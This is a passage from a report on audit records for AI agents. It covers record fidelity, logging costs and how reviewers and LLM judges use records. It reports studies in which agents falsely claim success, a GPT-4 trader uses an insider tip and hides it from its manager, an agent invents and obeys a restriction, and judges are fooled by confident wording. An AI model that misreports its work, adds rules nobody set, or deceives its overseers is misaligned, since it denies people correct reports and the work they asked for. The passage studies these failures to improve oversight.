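Like B's scheme for signed decision records, the texts by Sharif and Sahu are Internet-Drafts from individuals, proposals that have not been adopted as standards. Each expires after six months unless its author replaces it. Sahu's draft includes a comparison with seven others that define overlapping formats, so a company that builds on one of them cannot assume that auditors' software will support it. A related document, RFC 9943, has passed the draft stage and was published in June 2026. It describes an architecture for public logs that issue receipts for signed statements, but it doesn't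 define what an agent should record.

### Well-formed records that are false

A record can survive every test of integrity and completeness and still be untrue. Brandes separates four properties of a decision record, which need different kinds of review:

| Property | Question | How to find out | Failure in the server example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Does the record have the required form? | Software | The result field is empty |
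| Adequacy | Are the answers specific enough to use? | A reader | The raw output is just "ok" |
| Fidelity | Is the record true? | Evidence from outside the record | The output has a false snapshot date |
| Merits | Was the decision right? | Judging the decision against the policy and the facts | The snapshot is too old, but the agent deletes the volume |

To show what software can detect, Brandes wrote three fictional records of decisions: a label for an item in a dataset, permission to publish an image, and a flag on a change to a clinical trial's public registration. Brandes then produced 164 variants with one defect each and ran four checks on them. A schema check tested whether each file had the required fields with the right types of value. The others tested for empty answers, missing fields specific to the subject, and contradictions, such as a rule that cites evidence not listed in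 the record.

| Defect | Variants | Rejected by the schema check | Rejected by at least one of the four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required section deleted | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Answer left empty | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Field specific to the subject deleted | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Contradiction between fields | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 164 | 51 | 164 |

Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, so the perfect total doesn't show how often such checks would catch errors in real records. The records that passed are more informative. The schema check accepted one in which all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were empty.

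Another record passed all four checks although it was false. In the original record, annotators disagreed two to one about a dataset label, and a model sided with the minority. The false version described the decision as unanimous. It was complete, specific and consistent, so a reader could not have told from the record alone that it was false. Comparing it with the annotation platform's log would have exposed the false claim.

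Brandes also constructed a true record of a wrong decision. The rule was to flag changes made to a clinical trial after enrolment began. The system flagged a change made before then, and the record listed both the rule and the dates. The record passed the four checks too, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule. Similarly, the full snapshot entry for vol-17 is true and gives a reviewer enough information to show that the agent should not have deleted the volume.

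Stricter forms do not guarantee better answers. Brandes examined 25 real statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content or accounts. In one, the required field for the facts contained only "VIDE", French for "empty", which would pass a check for empty fields.

Outside evidence helps only if the false information has not reached it too. Dai and colleagues built a case in which the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before showing it to the model. The false result then appeared in both the harness's log and the ledger's copy of the messages. The ledger's process records still held the test program's real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs with a failing result to change. Outside evidence therefore has to come from as close as possible to the thing the check tested.

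### Matching checks and alternatives with outside records

The entries in the proposal differ greatly in how far an outside record can confirm them.

| Entry | Outside record | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check run on another system | That system's log or signed receipt | Whether the check tested the right condition |
| Check run on the agent's own machine | A separate log of processes and exit codes | What the output contained |
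| Proposal that a gateway refused | The gateway's log | Whether the agent tried another route |
| Alternative that the model named | The model provider's copy of the reply | Whether the agent might have chosen it |
| Option that the model never wrote down | None | Everything |

An investigator would check the snapshot lookup by comparing the harness's log with the storage system's. If only the harness's log contains the lookup, the agent may never have run it. If only the storage system's log contains it, the harness lost or dropped the entry. A skipped check appears in neither log, so the investigator still needs the company's list of expected checks to find it.

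The provider's copy of the model's reply can show whether the agent, before deleting the volume, wrote about asking the administrator, so it would expose an operator who added the remark after the complaint. Neither that copy nor a signature on the entry would support the agent's stated reason for not asking.

If the agent's log lists no alternatives, the agent may have had no other serious option, or it may have been about equally likely to compress the old logs and not recorded that. The harness's log, the provider's copy and the storage system's records would be the same in both cases, so comparing them can't show which is true. Resampling the decision might show that the agent often chooses compression.

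## What the records cost

A check entry like the one for vol-17's snapshot can take time and money to produce and keep. The storage system has to run the lookup, software has to write and perhaps sign the entry, and the company has to store it. If the entry includes the agent's own words, such as a reason for rejecting an alternative, a model also has to compose them. Writing an entry usually takes less than a millisecond, but composing the words takes a large model a second or more and can make every later step of the task slightly more expensive.

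### Writing and signing an entry

Published overheads can look large as percentages when the tasks are short. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) tested a system in which a gateway approves each action and a recorder signs and chains the entries. It added about 2.7 ms to each task. A minimal task with one tool call went from 4.1 ms to 6.8 ms, an increase of 65.9%, while a batch of 50 parallel calls went from 61.2 ms to 63.9 ms, an increase of 4.4%.

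Neither baseline is long enough to include a call to a large model, which takes seconds. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), every round of work involved a model, and the permission checks and hash-chained log entry took at most 0.008% of the total time. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports a 93-fold increase over its baseline, but the software still recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core.

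The table compares Rhodes and Kang's system with five other designs. The design in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) writes a hash-chained record whenever information enters or leaves an agent's context or memory. The one in *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each claim in an agent's answer to a source passage and to the logged steps behind the claim. *CascadeLedger* (2026) audits requests that pass through several models. The other two are *Agent Flight Recorder* and Figuera's service-signed receipts.

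| System | Time to write (1,000 µs = 1 ms) | Size | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia | 12.5–81.6 µs | 524 bytes | Python prototype, 20,000 records |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | 48 µs | 512 bytes | One computer, mostly simulated events |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.19 ms | 1,876 bytes | Average per task run |
| *CascadeLedger* | 0.24 ms | 1,168 bytes | One machine, per request of about four events |
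| Figuera | 0.45 ms | 467 bytes | One laptop, with a mock public log |
| Rhodes and Kang | 2.7 ms | 1.1 KB for eight events, compressed | One desktop computer, 1,000 trials |

Four of the six are prototypes tested on a single machine, so their figures give little evidence about the effects of network delays or of many agents sharing one log. Figuera suggests sending receipts to the public log in the background, after the service has answered the agent. That would not work for a record that must exist before an action takes effect, such as an approval in Shaw's service. If writing each such record to a remote system took 50 ms, 200 actions would take 10 seconds longer.

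Publishing checkpoints can also cost money. *Agent Flight Recorder* combines every 100 events into one hash and publishes it on a blockchain. The projected fees for 100,000 events are $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

Verifying a record is much faster than repeating the work. Hu and colleagues needed 0.47 ms to confirm that a claim, its source and the log matched, and 16.88 seconds to rerun the task. But this check cannot show that the source supports the claim or that the agent would do the same thing again.

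### Storing entries

The entries themselves need little space. At the sizes Rhodes and Kang measured, entries for 10,000 tasks a day would take up about 330 MB after 30 days. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for six months, which would take about 2 GB at that rate.

The percentage of extra storage also depends on the baseline. Hu and colleagues report only 16.9% because each receipt accompanies a detailed log of 11,243 bytes. The records in *Agent Flight Recorder* are much smaller than those receipts, but they are 88% larger than plain log entries.

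Raw inputs and outputs take up far more space. Figuera's receipts stay at 467 bytes however much data the agent sends, because they contain only hashes of it. Rhodes and Kang estimate that keeping the raw data could add 10 to 100 times the size of the entries for an agent that reads long documents, which would turn the 2 GB into 20 to 200 GB. Screenshots are larger still. Shah and Kathrotia put a thousand of them at hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, compared with half a megabyte for a thousand text records. A harness can often fetch a file again later, but it can't recreate a screenshot of a page that has since changed.

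### A budget for 200 actions

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that an agent takes 200 actions, one per model call, and composes a 150-token entry for each. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Composing the entries costs

200 × 150 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $0.75

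Rereading them can cost much more. An entry that stays in the transcript becomes input to every later call. The second call includes one earlier entry, the third includes two, and the last includes 199. For n actions with entries of m tokens, the extra input is

m × n(n − 1) / 2

Rereading the entries in a task with 200 actions uses 2,985,000 tokens and costs $14.93, about 20 times as much as composing them. This cost grows with the square of the number of actions, so it would be about $60 for a task with 400 actions.

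Few companies need to pay this much, because providers offer prompt caching. The provider keeps the processed transcript and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. On Opus 5, putting text into a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later reading costs a tenth of the normal price. Caching the first 199 entries once costs $0.19, and rereading them costs $1.48.

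Newer models have different prices. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with cache reads at $0.20. Fable 5.2, a more capable model, costs $8 and $40, also with cache reads at $0.20, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's prices, which date from 9 November 2026, were 20% below the previous version's.

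| Total for 200 entries | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the transcript, no caching | $15.68 | $12.54 | $25.08 |
| Kept in the transcript, with caching | $2.41 | $1.34 | $2.09 |
| Stored outside the transcript | $0.75 | $0.60 | $1.20 |

The Fable 5.2 column assumes the usual 1.25 multiplier for writing text to the cache. All the totals exclude the rest of the transcript, which the agent needs anyway. The cache expires after five minutes, so caching saves less if the agent often waits longer than that, for example for a long test or a person's approval. Writing to a one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price.

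To store entries outside the transcript, the harness saves each one to the log and removes it from the transcript before the next call. Removing it later would change text that the provider has already cached, so the provider would have to reprocess everything after that point. The agent still sees its tool results, but it loses its own notes and might reconsider an option it has already rejected.

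If the harness filled in the other fields and the model supplied only a 40-token reason for each entry, writing 200 entries with Opus 5 would cost $0.20.

Generating the entries also takes time. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5's speed as 52.8 tokens a second, so a 150-token entry takes about 2.8 seconds and 200 entries take nine and a half minutes. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis reports a measured speed of 103 tokens a second for that model, at which the same 200 entries would take about five minutes. Signing them would take a fraction of a second.

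### Running the checks

Running a check can cost far more than recording it. A snapshot lookup is quick, but a large test suite may run for minutes, and its output enters the transcript, which the model rereads on every later call. If a test returns 10,000 tokens after the 50th of 200 actions, the model reads 1.5 million extra tokens over the remaining 150 calls. Without caching, that costs $7.50 on Opus 5, ten times as much as writing all 200 entries. Giving the model a shortened version of the output avoids most of this cost.

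Checks that run as code, such as Althoubi's tests of shell commands, take milliseconds and use no tokens. A second model, by contrast, has to read the material and write an answer for every check. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026), an agent could get advice from a second model when commands kept failing, when it made no progress, when it tried to finish, and after every ten steps. The advice made the agent more expensive without improving its success rate, but the comparison covered only 21 tasks and could have missed a modest benefit.

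Occasional investigations are affordable. Resampling one decision 30 times from a 50,000-token transcript, with 500 tokens of output each time, would cost about $7.90 on Opus 5, or about $1.40 if every sample after the first read the transcript from the cache.

### Effects on task success

Recording seems to have almost no effect on an agent that cannot see the records. Hu and colleagues compared matched runs with receipts switched on and off. The agents completed 71.39% of tasks either way, and the full sequence of events was identical in 99.86% of the comparisons.

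Nobody seems to have published a similar test in which an agent writes its own check entries during long tasks. The closest evidence is Rastogi's pilot, in which naming a rejected candidate hardly changed small models' accuracy on single questions. Over 200 actions, though, the entries would add 30,000 tokens to the transcript, which could force the harness to summarise older material sooner. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. The entries could therefore cause a summary to drop the instructions that the checks were meant to enforce. Storing the entries outside the transcript avoids this risk.

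### What to record in full

A company can keep more detailed records for actions that are harder to undo or where a mistake would do more harm.

| Action | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo, or high stakes | Deleting vol-17, paying an invoice | Every check with its raw output, the rejected alternatives, any approval |
| Can be undone with some effort | Changing a server's settings | The action, the checks and their results, with raw output for a limited time |
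| Easy to undo, low stakes | Creating a temporary file | The tool call and its result |

The log should include refused proposals and failed checks at every level, because they take little space and investigators often need them. Reading data may also belong in the top row, because a company cannot undo a leak of customer records.

In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes a signed document that sorts an agent's calls into those that run automatically, those that need a person's confirmation and those that are forbidden. A company could set a level of recording for each class. The classes can depend on a call's arguments as well as on the tool, so deleting a test volume could require fewer records than deleting the only copy of a customer's data. Racioppi is still building the system and has no measurements yet.

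The harness cannot always predict which lookups will matter. The server agent looked up vol-17's snapshot before it proposed the deletion, so the lookup was an ordinary low-stakes read at the time. One solution is to keep all raw outputs until the task ends, then delete them if the agent did nothing hard to undo.

Sampling works better for reviews than for records. If a company fully records 5% of deletions, there is a 95% chance that it has no full record of the one that goes wrong. It can instead record every deletion and rerun or closely review 5% of them. Sampling can also speed up automated audits. In *CascadeLedger*, a sampled replay took 1.63 ms, compared with 4.68 ms for a full one.

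If a company cannot introduce everything at once, Shah and Kathrotia recommend starting with actions and their authorizations. They recommend adding labels that show where information came from next, and then records of summaries and restored states.

### The privacy cost of raw outputs

Raw outputs let a reviewer check them against a stricter condition months later, but they can contain passwords, medical details and private messages. The line about vol-17's snapshot is harmless, while a lookup to confirm that a customer asked for a refund might return the whole conversation.

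Racioppi would replace sensitive values in the log with hashes. This is in line with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, under which organisations should keep no more personal data than they need. But a plain hash gives little protection to a value that is easy to guess, such as a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and compare the results with the log. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. They would use an encrypted or access-controlled store for the full text that reviewers need.

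*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event's contents with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read nothing else. However, the software derives these keys from a shared key for each group of events, and an auditor who obtains the shared key can read the whole group. The shared key also makes deletion harder, because an event remains readable after its own key is destroyed if the software can derive that key again. Destroying the shared key makes the other events unreadable too, unless the company re-encrypts them first. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR depends partly on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals.

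The system leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it. Any option that the agent named only in its reasoning would be missing from the record. Even with encryption, Figuera's public receipts show which service signed them and which receipts came from the same access token.

How long a company should keep raw outputs depends on how long a mistake can go unnoticed. Vol-17 had been detached for six weeks when the agent deleted it, so its owner might not miss the data for another month or two. If the company had erased the raw outputs after 30 days, it would still have a hash of the snapshot lookup but could no longer show that the snapshot dated from 23 February.

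## How people and automated reviewers use the records

Detailed records are worth the effort only if they help readers judge an agent's work correctly. These readers include the person who delegated the task, models that grade the work, and the agent itself in later sessions.

### Researchers reviewing long runs

When an agent works unattended for an hour or more, the person who set the task has to judge decisions they never saw. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Atlas, a workspace for reviewing such decisions, with 14 researchers who already used AI agents. Each researcher submitted two questions from their own work. An agent spent about 84 minutes on each question, searching for papers, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. The researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat transcript and a file viewer.

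Atlas adds a tree that starts from the research question and branches where the agent chose between directions. The tree shows which directions the agent pursued, deferred and ruled out. Atlas can also arrange the agent's outputs in other ways, such as a table or a timeline. The ordinary transcript also contained the deferred and ruled-out directions, but the researchers had to find them in a long text.

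| Median rating | Ordinary workspace | Atlas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions (1–7) | 3.8 | 6.0 | 0.0002 |
| Making sense of the outputs (1–7) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.0005 |
| Workload (0–20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.0004 |

All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. One noticed that the agent had proposed four or five hypotheses but tested only two, and chose two of the untested ones for follow-up experiments.

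These measures are the researchers' own ratings. Suh and colleagues did not test whether the researchers understood the runs correctly or found more mistakes. The strongest effect was on confidence (p = 0.0001), which measured whether the researchers felt able to defend their understanding of the run and build on its results. More confidence is useful if they understood the run correctly, but a reviewer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate is more likely to approve bad work.

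The study also cannot isolate the tree's effect, because Atlas changed how the outputs were displayed too. The runs in the ordinary workspace happened to contain about a quarter more items, mostly papers, which may have added to the workload.

The agent recorded the alternatives during the run in lines marked "Deferred" and "Ruled out". The average run had 22 deferred and 6 ruled-out options, but some may be filler because the agent's prompts required such lines, sometimes two or three deferred options at a time. Eight of the researchers used the list as a source of ideas for further work. Whether the agent took an option seriously hardly matters for that purpose, but it would matter to an auditor who wanted to know what the agent had considered.

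Six of the researchers later used Atlas for about a week. One had understood from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. To find out how often the records reveal such errors, researchers could plant known errors in agents' runs and count how many of them reviewers find with and without the extra records.

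### Automated judges and false success

Many companies use a language model to read the log of a run and judge whether the agent completed its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested such judges on false successes, in which an agent reports that it completed the task but the system it was working on shows that it didn't.

Some of the runs came from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps for email, shopping and payments. The agents wrote "success" or "fail" in a status field, and separate tests checked what had changed in the apps. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a status. This rate doesn't cover all failures, because Advani excluded 3,120 runs without a status and agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished. The remaining two designs used old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

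In tests of newer models on tau2-bench, a customer service simulation, false successes made up 36% of failures. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. The customer's checks may have prevented false reports, though the telecoms tasks differed in other ways too.

Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the experiments on stated reasons, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A high score means that a judge usually rates false successes as more suspicious than the runs in a comparison group. On tau2-bench, where the comparison group was real successes, none of the five judge models scored above 0.65 with any prompt. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

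Confident closing language misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that ended by claiming completion 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed" than runs that ended by admitting failure. Hiding the agent's words was not enough to fix the problem. The best score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed, compared with 0.58 with the message included.

On AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls, and the best score was 0.54. According to Advani, the judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data and changed nothing. The score is weaker evidence of poor judging than it seems, because all 200 runs had failed. It measured how well the judges separated false successes from admitted failures, but they were asked whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would have answered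 "no" every time and could have scored exactly 0.5. Scores well below 0.5 are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 with a checklist, so it usually rated the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures.

On tau2-bench, a simple classifier that looked for telltale words and phrases did better than the best judge. When each method could flag 10% of the runs for a person to review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in about 20–25% of cases, for both classifiers and judges.

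Automated review may still work despite these results. FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the earlier records, caught most of the unfaithful claims, though it also used a much newer model than Advani's judges. A question about one claim directs the judge to particular evidence instead of letting it rely on its overall impression of the run, as a general question such as "did the agent succeed?" does.

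### When the log outweighs the evidence

Some agents use a small, fast model for routine decisions such as whether to stop, continue or buy. This decision model reads the goal, a record of the agent's earlier steps and the current state of the environment, and gives a probability for each option. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, studied what happens when the record and the environment disagree. One of their cases, shortened here, concerns a phone:

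```
goal:     turn on Wi-Fi
record:   tapped 'Wi-Fi toggle'
          note: "successfully completed: Turn on Wi-Fi"
screen:   Wi-Fi toggle: Off
```

The decision model assigned a probability of 0.65 to stopping and declaring the task done. The researchers call this claim laundering because the agent's unsupported claim becomes a decision that looks independent.

Researchers built five versions of each of 1,235 decisions from phone use, household tasks and online shopping. The versions differed only in whether the record included the action, whether it included a claim of success, and whether the environment showed that the action had worked. The researchers tested four decision models in all three settings. In all 12 combinations of model and setting, part of the record affected the decision more on average than the environment did. When the record contained a false claim of success, the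 models still stopped, moved on or bought the item in 53–100% of cases.

A truthful record could mislead them too. Jev, a commercial decision model, was about 10 times as likely, on average, to declare a phone task complete when the log included a tap that had no effect. Showing that the tap had worked raised the likelihood further, but by less than a factor of two. A log should therefore record an attempt separately from evidence that it took effect. In the server example, "delete_volume" records the attempt, and a later lookup showing that vol-17 no longer exists would confirm the effect.

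Records written by a model can mislead the models that read them. A 9-billion-parameter model was shown the screens from before and after failed steps and told to be critical, but it still reported success in 78 of 200 summaries (39%). Three decision models declared the task complete in 77–94% of cases when they read these false summaries, compared with 26–48% when they read accurate summaries of the same steps.

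Removing the record is not a good solution, because it also tells the model how far the task has progressed. Without it, one phone model rejected 93% of the correct completions. A better approach is to ask the decision model separately whether the last step worked. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried this in live agents while making 30–40% of the relevant actions fail silently:

| Tasks completed | Simulated phone | Household tasks | Online shopping |
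|---|---|---|---|
| No extra check | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Separate question | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| EviGate | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |

EviGate reads the decision model's activations and blocks a decision if they suggest that the last step failed. It was the only method that helped in all three settings, but it needs access to the model's internals and a few hundred labelled examples from the same kind of agent. On the household tasks, random blocking at a similar rate achieved 58.2%, because most of the checked steps had failed and retrying them was usually right.

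### Later sessions of the same agent

An agent may also read its own records. When a transcript becomes too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter text, a step called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) studies one case in which compaction made a coding agent abandon its plan.

A user had asked the agent to stop stray spaces and line breaks from appearing in text copied from a terminal. The agent investigated and decided to intercept the terminal program's own copy function. Compaction happened before it had written any of the code. Afterwards, it built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki restored the session to the moment before compaction and ran it many times with different methods:

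| What the agent could read afterwards | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| Its own visible messages word for word, with tool calls shortened | 24 of 35 |
| A digest made by a program, with recent messages kept | 12 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

The researchers designed the second method themselves. The experiment covered a single case and measured whether the agent continued with its plan, not whether the resulting code was better.

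The agent had doubted whether its plan was possible and had resolved the doubt in its reasoning, but the model that wrote the summaries did not see that reasoning. In 26 of the 35 summaries, that model stated flatly that the plan could not work. Some agents then treated this as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no public way to intercept the copying. In these runs, which used a small Qwen model, the wording of the summary was not clearly linked to the outcome. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept the plan in none of 20 runs after a model-written summary, compared with 14 of 20 after a version of the researchers' method that could not retrieve the earlier reasoning.

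The researchers' method also included instructions to distinguish earlier claims from evidence and an explanation of how to search the full history. Without this guidance, 20 of 35 runs kept the plan instead of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. But agents looked up the design or earlier decisions only when they had the guidance, in 8 of 37 lookups. Six of those eight lookups returned the original plan, and five of those six runs kept it.

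A record can also preserve a mistake. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, ran agents as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds for 60 days. In most of the runs, the agent began a new conversation each day but could read the notes it had saved. One agent, using a Qwen model, had to deal with a rent review by day 26:

- On day 19, the system rejected its request because the evidence did not match the procedure.
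- The agent guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry".
- On day 24, it reported that it had not tried again because no such entry had arrived.

The rejection did not require another record. The agent made up that condition, wrote it in a note, and five days later treated the note as a requirement. Zhang and colleagues classified 18.9% of 1,936 failures across six systems as self-imposed restrictions of this general kind.

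They also tested the effect of a false note directly by giving Qwen3-Max one that wrongly forbade it to contact someone, at six points with ten runs each. The agent made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 runs with the false note and in all 60 with a corrected one. It made no forbidden contact in 360 control runs with a genuine ban, so correcting the note did not simply make it ignore restrictions. The researchers wrote these notes themselves, so the test does not measure how often agents write false ones.

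A later session may mistake a condition in the "reconsider if" field of an alternatives entry for company policy. For example, the server agent might write that it will ask the administrator only when the roster shows someone on duty. The entry should show whether the condition comes from a rule, with a reference to that rule, or from the agent's own judgement. A later session should be free to reconsider a condition that came from the agent.

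### When people or models know that records count

Record-keeping can change the behaviour it is meant to document. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 22% said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping was introduced. Some changes were good, such as recording customers' orders more carefully. But 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping.

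One survey respondent described colleagues who made mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. The survey did not measure how often this happens, and its respondents came from an online recruitment platform and were describing human employees. Chappidi and colleagues also mention falsified records as one of several ways people could undermine record-keeping, but not as a measured result.

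The study also discusses a simpler kind of evasion. Some companies record when employees swipe a badge to enter the office, so some employees swiped in and soon left. Amazon then began counting only office visits that lasted at least two hours. The original records were accurate, but they no longer measured what the company cared about.

If training rewards logs that look thorough, an agent may learn to write them whether or not its work was thorough, even if it never expects an audit. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on trading agents, that rewards shape the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, so the reasoning is not a record of how the model decided. They give no experiment to support this, and the risk probably depends on the reward. Of the models they discuss, Fin-R1 received rewards for correct,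 well-structured answers, which could directly favour tidy explanations. Alpha-R1 received rewards based on investment returns, which do less to encourage writing for a reader.

Researchers could test whether rewarding an agent for how good its log looks makes the log less accurate. They could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, reward only one for how good its log looks to a judge, and compare how often each copy's statements match the harness's records. Meanwhile, a company can avoid rewarding the text of rationales. Rewarding the number of checks would be risky too, because an agent could run many easy checks that never fail.

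### Treating the agent's account as a claim

Ren and colleagues describe an agent's explanation as "a claim to test, not a record". They recount an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and received an insider tip. In most runs it used the tip, and it usually hid its reason for trading from its manager. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have missed this, but comparing the time of the tip with the time of the trade would at least have given grounds to investigate.

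They sort evidence about agents into five kinds, much as an auditor would. The examples from the server case are added here.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the deletion of vol-17 |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | "vol-17 is no longer in use and has a backup" |
| Internal records | The harness's entry for the snapshot lookup |
| Repeating or testing the decision | Replaying it with the snapshot lookup returning "no" |
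| Inspecting the model | Reading its activations before the decision |
| Outside confirmation | The storage provider's own list of snapshots |

Ren and colleagues recommend against approving any stage of an agent's work based only on the agent's own account. Reviewers can use a readable summary if every statement in it cites the records that support it. This requires suitable records, but none of the trading studies they reviewed recorded more than three of the five things they consider necessary to reconstruct a decision: the inputs with their times, the reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention.

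The reviewer also has to trace how a false claim affected later decisions. In an invented example from the survey, an agent reads an altered headline about the chipmaker Nvidia on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 leads to a review. If the log shows when the agent stored the belief and which decisions used it, the reviewer can find both purchases. If the log contains only the explanation for each trade, the reviewer may correct one decision and leave the belief in the agent's memory.

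A reviewer who checks only the agent's claims can miss what the agent left out. Both statements in the rationale for deleting vol-17 are true, so a reviewer who confirmed only those would approve the deletion. To find the missing week of data, the reviewer has to look for evidence that each of the company's conditions for deleting a volume was met, including those the agent never mentioned.
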